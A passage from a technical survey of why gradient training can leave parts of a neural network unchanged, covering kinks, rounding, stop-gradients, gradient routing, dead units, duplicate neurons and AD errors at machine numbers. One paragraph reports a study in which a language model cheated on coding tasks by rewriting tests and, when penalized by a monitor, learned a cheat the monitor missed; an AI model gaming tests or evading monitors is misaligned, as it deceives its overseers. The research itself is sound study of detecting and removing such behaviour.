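The function is positive in these four directions but negative in some directions between them. SGD jumps a quarter turn at each step and passes over the descending directions. The flow has to turn continuously, so it enters a descending direction and moves away from the origin.

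The cycle is stable, which means that small errors shrink instead of building up. SGD therefore converges to the origin from an open set of starting points, and a random start has a positive probability of landing in that set. The same holds for an open set of small slopes added to the function. For any fixed bound on the noise, Li can construct a function for which the failure persists under every sequence of noise within the bound, even one chosen by an adversary. The function is smooth around every point that SGD visits, and the length of the gradient at these points stays at or above a fixed positive value, so the failure requires neither an AD error nor a vanishing gradient.

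The comparison with the flow is less reliable here because SGD's distance from the origin is about the size of its next step. Reducing the learning rate doesn't help, because the distance shrinks with it.

Both papers construct functions of only two parameters to produce this behavior. They prove that the general convergence theorems cannot rule it out, but they don't estimate how often it occurs in the loss of a real network.

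### Noise and regularity

Li and Hu also prove that SGD has zero probability of converging to certain points, such as the origin in their example, if the noise at each step is Gaussian with the same positive variance in every direction throughout training. The result covers any specified point where zero enters the Clarke subdifferential only through averaging, or not at all. It holds for all locally Lipschitz definable functions and for learning rates that shrink like 1/k or somewhat more slowly.

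The two results differ because Gaussian noise can produce large disturbances. Noise of length at most 0.005 can never push the run out of its cycle between the axes. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so from any position it has some chance of pushing the run into a region from which it escapes, and over infinitely many steps it eventually does. The size of the function's slopes doesn't change whether the run escapes, but it can make the escape take very long.

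Another way to exclude these points is to restrict the function. Li reports that Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2026) proved that SGD converges to a local minimum for subdifferentially regular functions. These functions have no kinks that open downwards, so |x| belongs to the class but −|x| does not. The result assumes that the run stays bounded, that the noise and step sizes meet certain conditions, and that the function is definable and locally Lipschitz. It holds for almost every small slope added to the function. An earlier version of that work included a conjecture that regularity was unnecessary, which Li's example disproves.

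Regularity is a serious restriction for neural networks. Davis and colleagues point out that even (1 − ReLU(x))², the squared error of a single ReLU with a target of 1, is not regular. Its slope drops from 0 to −2 as x passes zero, which makes a downward kink. The positive result therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks in general.

The noise in ordinary training also differs from the noise in these theorems. It comes from the choice of batch, so a component whose computed gradient is zero on every training example gets no batch noise. Adding Gaussian noise to every parameter would make such a component drift at random, but the gradient would still give it no direction.

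## When the gradient is right and structure still persists

A component can stay unchanged through training even when AD returns the correct gradient at every step. The loss may be flat around the component's current weights, or the program may exclude the component from differentiation. Correct gradients can also change every weight in a group while preserving the relationship between them, as when exact copies of a component receive the same updates and stay identical.

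### Staircases

Suppose the rest of a network rounds the average of two tied copies to the nearest whole number. AD returns a slope of zero for both copies. If both output t, the result is g(t) = round(t), which also has a slope of zero except where it jumps, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on. Away from these jumps, the two computed slopes therefore add up to g′(t), as in the sum rule.

The argument fails at the next step, which infers that g is constant because its slope is zero. This inference is valid for absolutely continuous functions, because their total change equals the integral of their slope. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the rounding function rises by 1 but its slope integrates to 0, since the whole change happens in the jump at 0.5.

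The simplest staircase function is the step function H(x), which is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023) point out in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* that AD correctly computes its derivative as zero at every x except 0, but that this derivative contains no information about the jump. Averaging the derivative over many nearby points doesn't help, because it is zero at those points too.

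It helps to average the function before differentiating it. When normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to x = 0.5, H returns 1 about 69% of the time. This probability rises smoothly with x, and its slope at x = 0.5 is 0.35. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger built a tool that estimates such slopes for programs with branches. But noise alone doesn't remove a staircase's protection, because the training method also has to compare the function's values on both sides of a jump, which plain backpropagation never does.

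Engineers routinely run into this problem when they train quantized networks, which store numbers in very few bits. If a network rounds its activations, the loss is piecewise constant in the weights, as *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless for training. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function, with slope 1, in the backward pass.

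In the earlier example of a rounded parameter c = 2.2 with a target of 3, the true slope is 0, so SGD never moves c and the correct gradient shields it from training. The straight-through estimator instead gives a slope of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2, which is incorrect but does train c. With a learning rate of 0.1, c rises to 2.4 and then to 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the loss falls from 1 to 0. *StableQAT* (2026) describes the mismatch between the straight-through gradient and the function as substantial. The estimator also leaves one flat region in place, since according to *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), it suppresses gradients for values outside the range that the number format covers.

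A ReLU network can't contain a true jump, because it is continuous, but it can contain a steep ramp between two flat stretches:

ramp(x) = p·ReLU(x − 0.5) − q·ReLU(x − 0.6), with p = q = 10

The ramp p·ReLU(x − 0.5) − q·ReLU(x − 0.6), with p = q = 10, is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above x = 0.6. At x = 1 its slope in x is 10 − 10 = 0, so no gradient reaches the component that computes x. However, p and q still receive gradients. If the target is 0, the slope of the squared error is 1 in p and −0.8 in q. With the thresholds fixed and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes p to 9.99 and q to 10.008. The ramp's slope at x = 1 is then −0.018, and the component that computes x receives a gradient again. A staircase made of trainable weights is therefore fragile unless something else keeps those weights in place.

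### Choices inside a model

Selecting an item by its score also makes the output a step function. Suppose a network gives two items the scores 3.0 and 2.9 and outputs the value of the higher-scoring one. If the values are 5 and 7, the output is 5. Raising the lower score by 0.05 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.2 switches the output to 7. At the original scores, the output's slope with respect to each score is zero. By contrast, max(a, b) outputs the higher score itself, so its slope with respect to that score is nonzero.

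Some large language models contain such selectors. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use attention to combine information from earlier tokens. Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation with a small "index branch" that scores blocks of 128 tokens and keeps 16 of them for each group of attention heads. They tested the design on a model with 109 billion parameters, and the company MiniMax has released a model that uses it.

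The index branch determines which text the attention can use, but the next-token prediction loss gives the branch's weights no gradient. Lai and colleagues therefore train the branch with a separate loss that measures how far its scores differ from the main attention's weights on the selected tokens. They also put a stop-gradient on the branch's input, so this loss changes only the branch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on another large language model, describes a similar selector that keeps 2,048 tokens. Its developers trained the selector alone for 1,000 steps, with every other parameter frozen, then trained it alongside the rest of the model for 15,000 steps, still with its own loss.

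These selectors are part of working language models and would be shielded from training without the extra loss. That loss trains them to imitate the attention, which isn't quite the same as training them to improve the model's predictions. After the warm-up, it compares the selector with the attention only on selected tokens, so it doesn't directly correct the selector for leaving out a useful block.

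A language model also makes a discrete choice whenever it samples a token and feeds it back as input. Backpropagation can't pass through the sampled token, but reinforcement learning can still train the weights that produced it. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the slope of the chosen token's log-probability. Suppose a parameter θ sets the probability p of token A through the logistic function, and A earns a reward of 1 while token B earns 0. The slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5. REINFORCE gives 0.5 when the model samples A and 0 when it samples B, which averages to the same 0.25.

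This signal becomes very weak when the model almost always makes the same choice. If token A has probability p = 0.0001, the slope is about 0.0001, and 1,000 samples have about a 10% chance of including A at all. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, scores each response by how much its reward differs from the average for a group of responses to the same question. If every response in a group contains B and earns 0, all the differences are zero and the reward provides no gradient. A habit can survive reinforcement learning because the model rarely samples the better alternative.

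### Gradient stops

A stop-gradient instructs AD to return a zero derivative, which a staircase function has between jumps because its steps are flat. AD follows the instruction correctly, but the zero it returns is not the slope of the loss.

Several recent training methods use stop-gradients to divide a network into parts. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) splits the network into blocks with a stop-gradient at each boundary. The stop-gradients don't change the forward pass, but they mean the final loss trains only the last block. Each earlier block is trained on its own loss, computed from the predictions of a small auxiliary network, so different computers can update different blocks without waiting for gradients from later ones. *SOLO* (2026) applies this kind of training to language models with billions of parameters.

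*Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) puts a single stop-gradient halfway through a language model during post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. The first half still affects every prediction, but the task loss no longer trains it directly.

A stop-gradient protects only what comes before it. Let the prediction be v·sg(c), where sg is a stop-gradient, c = 2, v = 1 and the target is 6. The slope of the squared error in c is 0, but the slope in v is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. SGD raises v to 3, which fits the target without changing c. With a target of 0, SGD would also leave c unchanged but would reduce v to 0, removing c's influence on the prediction. A shielded component can therefore keep its weights and still lose its effect on the output, because training can change later layers to cancel that effect.

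### Gradient routing

Gradient routing uses stops selectively, so that particular data train only particular parts of a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define it as multiplying the gradients in the backward pass by weights that depend on the training example. In their code, a layer with activation a passes on

mask × a + (1 − mask) × sg(a)

This expression equals *a* for any mask, but the derivative that backpropagation computes with respect to *a* is the mask. A mask of 0 blocks the gradient for that example, and a mask of 1 gives ordinary backpropagation.

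In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues controlled where a network stored different kinds of information by blocking some of its gradients. They trained the network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them, with a penalty on the size of the encoding. They blocked gradients to the bottom 16 numbers for the digits 0 to 4, and to the top 16 for the digits 5 to 9. A separate decoder that received only the bottom 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

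The effect extended beyond the labeled data, a result that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they used masks to route the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal state. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the masks had never applied to those words.

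Much of the later work uses routing to remove dangerous knowledge, by routing it to a few designated parameters during training and deleting those parameters afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes where the mask applies. The original method blocks the gradient at an activation, which protects the layers before it but lets some layers after it keep learning. The new method computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero, which prevents this.

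Shilov and colleagues also measured how much information leaks into the rest of the model when labels are missing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish to a small designated part. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, that unlabeled text could train every parameter. After they deleted the designated part, the rest of the model had learned only as much Spanish from these 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1%. They attribute this to absorption. Unlabeled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the designated part, which already handled Spanish, than in the rest of the model. So even without a mask, a part of the network can receive little training on a subject because another part already handles it.

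In a test on Wikipedia, a model with 254 million parameters needed 350 steps of further training to relearn deleted biology knowledge, while a model that had lost the knowledge through RMU, a method applied after training, needed 50. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several removable modules, for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When a model trains on one of these subjects, the method updates the model's general weights less often than the subject's module, and sometimes freezes them. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used the method in its production models.

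In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) used routing against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. They froze an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, and added two sets of new neurons. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught one kind of cheating but not two others. When the monitor flagged a response, only the set of neurons intended for deletion learned from it.

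Before the deletion, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of its responses. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When flagged responses were penalized instead, the model learned a cheat that the monitor couldn't detect and used it about 26% of the time.

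These experiments show that shielding can work in models with billions of parameters while the rest of the network learns normally. But the masks are part of the training code, which SGD can't change. A network would have to produce the same effect with its weights alone, and would have much less control over which examples the protection covers.

### Silent units

A network's own weights most often block a gradient by keeping a unit switched off for every training input. For example, a hidden unit might add v·ReLU(u·x + b) to the output, with u = 1, b = −2 and v = 1. If every training input x lies between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input lies between −2 and −1, so the unit outputs 0 and the true slopes in u, b and v are all zero. The ReLU's kink at 0 isn't the cause, because the ReLU's input never reaches it.

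This unit has no influence on the training data, so it doesn't fully meet the definition of a shielded component there. But at x = 5 it adds 3 to the output. The unit could hold a response to a rare input that never occurs in training, and the gradient would not remove it. This is a limit of the data more than of AD, since any method that uses only the training loss would also miss the response.

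A saturated unit meets the definition. Suppose an activation function caps its output at 1, and the unit's input is 3 or more on every example. The unit always outputs 1, which affects the predictions. Its incoming weights have a true gradient of zero, although reducing them enough would change the loss. The outgoing weight still trains, so training can adjust the constant's contribution or remove it. With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, the slope gets extremely small but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic.

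In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) describe these units as traps that cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. If a unit's activation has zero slope on all the data, its incoming weights stay fixed, whichever batches SGD draws. Training then stays on a surface in parameter space because the gradient never points out of it.

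The theorem assumes that the unit stays saturated, which is harder to guarantee in a deep network than in the example above. A unit in a later layer takes its input from earlier layers, which keep training. If their output rises from at most 1 to 2.5, a unit with u = 1 and b = −2 switches on and receives a gradient, even though neither its weights nor the training data have changed. New data can have the same effect.

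To see whether such units appear in practice, Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of image network on 40 tasks in a row. Each task had 500 training steps and 5 new classes from Tiny ImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs. Depending on the type of network, the share of dead or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell. Normalization layers, which rescale the inputs to each unit, reduced both kinds.

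However, their measure counts a unit as dead if its output is practically zero on more than 95% of examples. The remaining examples can still give it a gradient, so the experiment doesn't show how many units had stopped training completely. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites earlier findings that the number of dead units doesn't reliably indicate lost plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. These models often accumulated dormant units as they lost plasticity, but the increase didn't match the decline in performance. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually instead of abruptly.

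### Identical copies

Units that are exact copies can receive large, correct gradients and still remain copies. Suppose swapping two units with parameters a and b doesn't change the loss, so L(a, b) = L(b, a). Differentiating both sides shows that the two units have the same gradient whenever a = b. SGD then changes both by the same amount, so they stay equal. Random batches don't separate them, because both gradients are computed on the same batch.

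This can prevent a network from learning a simple function. Take the prediction

v₁·ReLU(u₁·x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂·x)

and two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with a target of 1. The weights u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1 fit both examples perfectly. If all four weights start at 0.5, they all have a slope of −0.25 in the average squared error, and gradient descent raises them together to about 0.71. The prediction for x = 1 is then correct, but the prediction for x = −1 is still 0, and the error stays at 0.5. The two units behave like a single one.

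Joudaki and colleagues prove that copies can persist under a weaker condition than equal weights. Suppose two copies feed two other copies through these four weights:

| | To copy C | To copy D |
|---|---|---|
| From copy A | 1 | 3 |
| From copy B | 3 | 1 |

If A and B both output 2, then C and D both receive 8. All four weights have the same slope, because each connects equal outputs to equal backward signals. SGD therefore changes them all by the same amount, so the larger weights stay 2 above the smaller ones. The gradient can't remove this structure, but the structure has no effect on the output as long as A and B are equal.

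Copies can even differ in size. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, study splitting a neuron in a ReLU network without biases. A neuron that computes a·ReLU(b·x) is replaced by several copies, with both a and b multiplied by c₁ in the first copy, c₂ in the second, and so on. The network's output is unchanged if the squares of these coefficients add up to 1.

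For example, let a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, so that the original neuron outputs 6. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, the new neurons output 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16 and 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84, which add up to 6. The gradients of the new neurons are 0.6 and 0.8 times the original gradient, so their sizes stay in the ratio 3 to 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under continuous gradient flow with a smooth loss, the larger network follows the same path as the smaller one throughout training, so the extra neurons add no new behavior.

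### Separating the copies

Joudaki and colleagues tested how hard it is to escape from this state. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Then they doubled its width by copying every unit and trained the larger network for another 500 epochs. The original network continued training for comparison. The results were as follows:

| Training method | Effect on exact copies |
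|---|---|
| SGD | They stay together |
| Adam, a common alternative to SGD | They stay together |
| Normalization layers alone | They stay together |
| SGD with separate noise for each weight | They separate, but only slightly in vision transformers |
| Dropout | They separate |

With dropout, one copy may be active at a given step while the other is not, so the two receive different gradients. In simple fully connected networks, a single step with noise 0.01 times the size of the gradient was enough to make the copies start to separate. This suggests that the copies were in an unstable position, where small differences grow.

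That isn't true of all copies. In the example with x = 1 and x = −1, both units are inactive at x = −1, so small differences between them don't help there. A disturbance has to push u₁ or u₂ below zero before the gradient can separate the units. Joudaki and colleagues also cite Chen and others (2023), who found that ordinary batch noise can attract SGD toward sets of identical units.

The last test used a slowly changing prediction task with 5 million examples. During the first half, plain SGD gradually made the network's internal features less diverse, and the error rose. Both trends reversed in the second half, when training switched to continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces the least useful units with new random ones. Dropout, which had separated the artificial copies, had mixed or even harmful effects on this task.

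### Weight decay at zero gradient

If weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction of 0.0001 at each step, the share of a weight that remains after 10,000 steps without a gradient is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

When weight decay shrinks a weight that helps reduce the loss, the gradient usually opposes the shrinkage. A shielded weight receives no such gradient, so nothing counteracts the decay.

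The consequences depend on the kind of component:

- **A rounded parameter** of 2.2 falls below 1.5 after about 3,830 steps and then rounds to 1 instead of 2. With a target of 3, the loss rises from 1 to 4, and the gradient is still zero.
- **A saturated unit** with an input of 3 and a cap of 1 drops below the cap after about 11,000 steps, if the decay shrinks its input at the same rate. It then receives a gradient again.
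- **A silent unit** fades without switching on. If u, b and v all shrink to 37%, the unit from the earlier example still switches on at x = 2, but its output at x = 5 falls from 3 to about 0.4. Many training recipes exempt b from weight decay. In that case the threshold moves from 2 to about 5.4, and the unit no longer responds at x = 5 at all.

Weight decay at a single rate shrinks identical copies by the same factor, so they remain identical. Joudaki and colleagues list weight decay as a possible exception to their theorem about copies, because it can break some symmetries. In the four-weight example, the sums 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 shrink equally under a single rate and so stay equal, while the difference between the weights falls from 2 to about 0.74 after 10,000 steps. The copies can separate if the decay rate varies between weights, or if the optimizer rescales the decay separately for each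 weight, as Adam does when the decay is part of the gradient.

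## How often kinks are hit with machine numbers

Most of the guarantees so far hold at almost every point, which means they can fail on a set of measure zero. Every finite set of numbers has measure zero, and a computer can store only finitely many numbers, about 4.3 billion in a 32-bit format. A theorem can therefore be true for almost every real number and still fail for every number a computer can store.

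Restricting the theorems to definable functions doesn't close this gap. A definable program with one parameter has only finitely many exceptions, but the machine numbers could be exactly those exceptions.

### Wrong at every machine number

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, describe a program for which this happens. (Wonyeol Lee was also the first author of the 2020 paper on PAP functions.) The version below uses slightly different coefficients. Let M be a finite set of numbers and |M| the number of elements in it. The program computes

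f(x) = (1 − |M|)·x + the sum over all c in M of [ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x)]

Each bracket equals x − c, so it has slope 1. There are |M| brackets, so the slope of f is (1 − |M|) + |M| = 1 everywhere. But when x is in M, one bracket is at its kink, and AD gives it slope 0, as it does for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at zero. AD then computes the slope of f as (1 − |M|) + (|M| − 1) = 0.

For M = {0, 1, 2}, the function is f(x) = x − 3, and AD adds up these slopes:

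| x | −2x | Bracket for c = 0 | Bracket for c = 1 | Bracket for c = 2 | Computed slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AD is correct at 1.5 and at every other real number outside M. But on a computer that could store only 0, 1 and 2, it would be incorrect at every point, and SGD would never change x.

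The wrong answer doesn't have to be zero. If the brackets are multiplied by −4 and the first term becomes 13x, the true slope is 13 − 12 = 1, but AD returns 13 − 8 = 5 at all three points. Other coefficients give any slope one likes. (The formula printed in the paper is meant to return a chosen number λ, but it works out to λ + 1 − 1/|M|.)

The same program also gets around the sum rule for tied copies. Let C(a, b) = f((a + b)/2). When both copies equal a number t in M, AD returns zero for both, although changing their shared value changes the output by the same amount. The sum rule allows finitely many exceptions, and in this case the exceptions include every value the copies can have. As with leogao's smooth functions, the second copy is unnecessary because f protects a single component just as well.

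Protecting one parameter this way takes about 130,000 ReLUs if M is the set of all 16-bit numbers, and about 8.6 billion if it is the set of all 32-bit numbers. The coefficients also have to stay fixed. Suppose they are trainable in the example with M = {0, 1, 2}, x is 1, and training minimizes f with a learning rate of 0.01. One step changes the coefficient of x from −2 to −2.01, that of ReLU(x) from 1 to 0.99, and that of ReLU(2 − x) from −1 to −1.01. The computed slope at x = 1 is then −2.01 + 0.99 + 1.01 = −0.01, which is no longer zero, though still far from the true slope of 0.99.

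A much smaller program is enough if the network can contain unusual functions. Lee, Park and Aiken consider ReLU(h(x)) − ReLU(−h(x)), where h is a smooth function with value 0 and slope 1 at every machine number. These two ReLUs make AD return 0 at every machine number, where the true slope is 1. If the machine numbers are whole numbers, one such h is sin(2πx)/(2π). Ordinary layers multiply by weights and add, so they don't contain functions like this.

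### A separate bias for every neuron

Lee, Park and Aiken prove much better results for more ordinary networks. These networks alternate between combining the previous layer's outputs smoothly, as a fully connected layer does, and applying a continuous activation function, such as ReLU, to each resulting number separately.

The best results require every neuron to have its own bias, a trainable number added to its input just before the activation function. Fully connected layers usually meet this requirement, but convolutional layers usually don't, because they apply the same small set of weights at many places in an image and use one bias for many outputs.

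If every neuron has its own bias, AD returns the true gradient wherever the network has one. This holds for all real parameters, with no exceptions of measure zero. The reason is fairly simple:

1. Suppose a ReLU's input is exactly 0. Its bias can push the input up or down without changing anything else in the same layer or earlier ones.
2. Pushing it up raises the ReLU's output with slope 1. Pushing it down has no effect.
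3. Suppose the network's output responds to this ReLU with slope d. The output then has slope d in the bias on one side and 0 on the other.
4. If the network is differentiable at this point, the two slopes must agree, so d = 0.
5. AD multiplies its chosen slope for the ReLU by d, so the choice makes no difference.

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) escapes this argument because neither ReLU can move without the other.

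The same reasoning gives a test for whether a network with separate biases has a derivative at its current parameters. It has none exactly when some neuron is at its kink and AD returns a nonzero slope with respect to that neuron's output. Backpropagation already computes these slopes, so the test takes little extra computation. For general programs, deciding whether a derivative exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

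Where the derivative doesn't exist, AD returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential. This element is a limit of true gradients at nearby points if the slope AD uses at each kink is also a limit of nearby slopes. For ReLU at zero, slopes of 0 and 1 meet this condition but 1/2 doesn't. PyTorch's `relu(x)` uses 0 and so meets it, while `maximum(x, 0)` uses 1/2 and doesn't.

These results leave out several common designs. They exclude max pooling because it compares several numbers instead of treating each one separately. They also exclude connections that carry a value around a ReLU, which are common in ResNets. A maximum of two copies can be built from ReLUs, but those ReLUs have no biases of their own, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the kind of tie that started the discussion of redundancy.

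Lee, Park and Aiken also state most of their results for one training example at a time. They found no easy way to extend the result about true gradients to the average loss over a batch.

### Counting the parameters at kinks

With separate biases, one can also count how many parameter settings lie at a kink. Fix every parameter except the bias of one ReLU. The ReLU's input is then some fixed number plus the bias, so at most one machine number makes it exactly 0. At most 1 in |M| of all settings therefore puts this ReLU at its kink. Adding this up over all the ReLUs gives

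share of settings without a derivative ≤ number of ReLUs / |M|

An activation function with two kinks counts twice. For a network with a million ReLUs, the bound depends heavily on the number format:

- With 32-bit parameters it is 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 0.023%.
- With 16-bit parameters it is 1,000,000 / 65,536, or about 15. A share can't exceed 1, so this says nothing.

The bound also grows with the data, because each example gives every ReLU another chance to land on zero. For a batch of 128 examples, the 32-bit bound rises to about 3%. For 60,000 examples it is about 14, which is above 1 and therefore also uninformative.

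Networks without biases have a similar bound. A weight can serve as a bias if its input is nonzero. If all the inputs to a ReLU are zero, as often happens, no weight can move it away from its kink. In ReLU(v·ReLU(u)), for example, u is negative in about half of all settings. The inner ReLU then outputs 0, and the outer one is at its kink for every v. But the output is also 0 at all nearby settings, and AD correctly returns 0 for both parameters. Problems can occur only at the edge of this region, where u = 0, so the bound counts only the edge. That is still one point per neuron in a ReLU network.

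In networks without biases, some of these points are AD errors, meaning that the network has a derivative there but AD returns a different value. Lee, Park and Aiken construct networks in which the share of such errors is at least a thirteenth of the bound, so the bound can't be lowered by more than a factor of 13 in general.

These shares weight every representable setting equally, but training doesn't reach all settings equally often. If a network has 1,000 biases in a 32-bit format and they all start at zero, every run begins at the same one of about 4.3 billion to the power of 1,000 possible bias settings. Exact copies are equally rare among the possible settings and equally easy to create on purpose. The bound means that kinks are uncommon among all parameter settings, but a shielded component would need an uncommon setting anyway.

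### Correct and still stuck

Even the perfect guarantee for networks with biases is weaker than it sounds. Suppose training tries to lower

F = ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂)

and x, b₁ and b₂ all start at 0. Both ReLUs are at their kinks, so AD returns 0 for all three parameters, and SGD never moves them. But x = −0.1 gives F = −0.1, and so does b₂ = 0.1. Lower values begin right next to the starting point.

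According to the theorem, AD makes no error here. F has no derivative at the origin, and zero is a valid Clarke subgradient there because, as in the earlier example ReLU(w₁) − ReLU(w₂), both ReLUs are off at some points right next to the origin.

Without the biases, the expression is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the same computed slope of 0 is wrong. Adding the biases changes the function so that this slope counts as correct, but it doesn't change the computed slope at the origin or help SGD leave that point.

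The biases make things worse in one respect. Without them, training stops only at x = 0, where AD gives the wrong derivative. With them, both ReLUs are off whenever b₂ < x < −b₁. The true gradient is zero throughout that region, and AD computes it correctly, so SGD changes none of the three parameters there, although a large enough change would lower F. If x, b₁ and b₂ are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero, then b₂, x and −b₁ are equally likely to come in any of six orders, so one random start in six lands in this region.

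A larger network usually has other paths by which a gradient can reach x, and other examples on which these ReLUs are on. Still, whether a component will train depends on whether the computed gradient is zero on every example, not on whether AD is correct.

### An exact zero at step 65

None of this shows how often ordinary training hits a kink. The main experiments on ReLU are in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, by David Bertoin, Jérôme Bolte and two colleagues. In theory, the slope that AD assigns to ReLU at zero has no effect on a run with random initial weights and a random learning rate. To test this in practice, Bertoin's group trained two PyTorch networks that were identical except for the slope at zero, which was 0 in one and 1 in the other.

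Both networks classified MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 neurons. They had the same initial weights and saw the same batches of 128 images in the same order. In 32-bit arithmetic, their weights were identical until step 65, when a neuron in the first hidden layer had an input of exactly 0 and the weights began to differ. A repeat of the slope-0 run matched the original throughout, so nothing else in the software caused the difference. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two networks stayed identical for many passes through the data.

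That zero appeared at step 65, after almost 18 million ReLU evaluations. Each step runs 2,128 ReLUs on 128 images, or about 272,000 evaluations. The total is roughly what one would expect from 32-bit numbers, which have a relative precision of about 1 in 17 million.

With the usual slope of 0, such a hit removes one image's contribution to one neuron's gradient for one step. The other 127 images can still change the neuron's weights, so shielding would require a zero gradient on every image at every step. If exact zeros occurred independently at this rate, the chance that one ReLU is at its kink for a whole batch would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁰⁰. A component is therefore very unlikely to be shielded at kinks unless something puts it there, such as a weight that starts at zero.

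Next, the group drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and compared the two slopes on all of MNIST. At 32 bits, 40% of the sets gave different gradients for at least one batch, compared with all of them at 16 bits and none at 64 bits. Across different networks and amounts of data, the 32-bit figure ranged from about 10% to 90%.

The bound from the previous theorems suggests far fewer hits. This network has 768 hidden ReLUs, and with 60,000 images the 32-bit bound is 768 × 60,000 / 4,294,967,296, or about 1%. Lee, Park and Aiken explain that the bound and the experiment don't conflict, because their proof assumes exact arithmetic and a real computer rounds at every operation. The experiment also drew its weights from a narrow range instead of all 32-bit numbers.

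Many weight settings had at least one affected batch, but few batches were affected overall. The paper reports 0.05% of batches at 16 bits and 0.0002% at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure looks too low. MNIST has 70,000 images, so if 40% of the settings had at least one affected batch, the share of affected batches should be at least 0.4/70,000 even with one image per batch, which is about 0.0006% and still very small.

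### Did the choice affect accuracy?

At first, the choice of slope for ReLU at zero seemed to affect training. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* reported that test accuracy fell as the slope moved further from 0, and that training sometimes became unstable. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a slope of 0 beat a slope of 1 by more than 10 percentage points, although this was based on only two runs. Batch normalization reduced the effect considerably, and the Adam optimizer reduced it by less.

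The same group published an erratum in 2023. According to *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, it showed a considerably smaller effect on learning than the original paper had claimed. The ImageNet gap is therefore poor evidence that kinks matter much in practice.

Martorella and Ramírez (2023), in *[Re]: Numerical Influence of ReLU'(0) on Backpropagation*, also found modest effects in a replication. They trained a fully connected network, ResNet18 and MobileNetV3 with Adam on MNIST and similar image sets. For the fully connected network, the losses for different slopes seemed to fluctuate around the same average at 32 bits, but there was a small, steady gap at 16 bits. When they tuned the slope together with MobileNetV3's other settings, the default of 0 was the most stable and performed best overall.

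### Ties in max pooling

Exact ties in max pooling are much more common than inputs of exactly zero to ReLU, because images contain areas of uniform color. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so identical patches of an image produce identical outputs, which tie in max pooling even at higher precision.

Ryan Boustany's *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* compares two rules for these ties. The usual one gives the whole slope to the first of the tied elements, and the other splits it evenly. The main test used VGG11, an image network with 11 layers, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 random sets of weights. Boustany counted a difference only if it exceeded a threshold, chosen to separate real disagreements from rounding noise. The table compares the results with those for ReLU:

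| Test | Share affected | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU slope of 0 or 1, fully connected network | Weight settings | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| ReLU slope of 0 or 1, fully connected network | Batches | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Max pooling, first element or even split, VGG11 | Weight settings | 100% | 100% | 0% |
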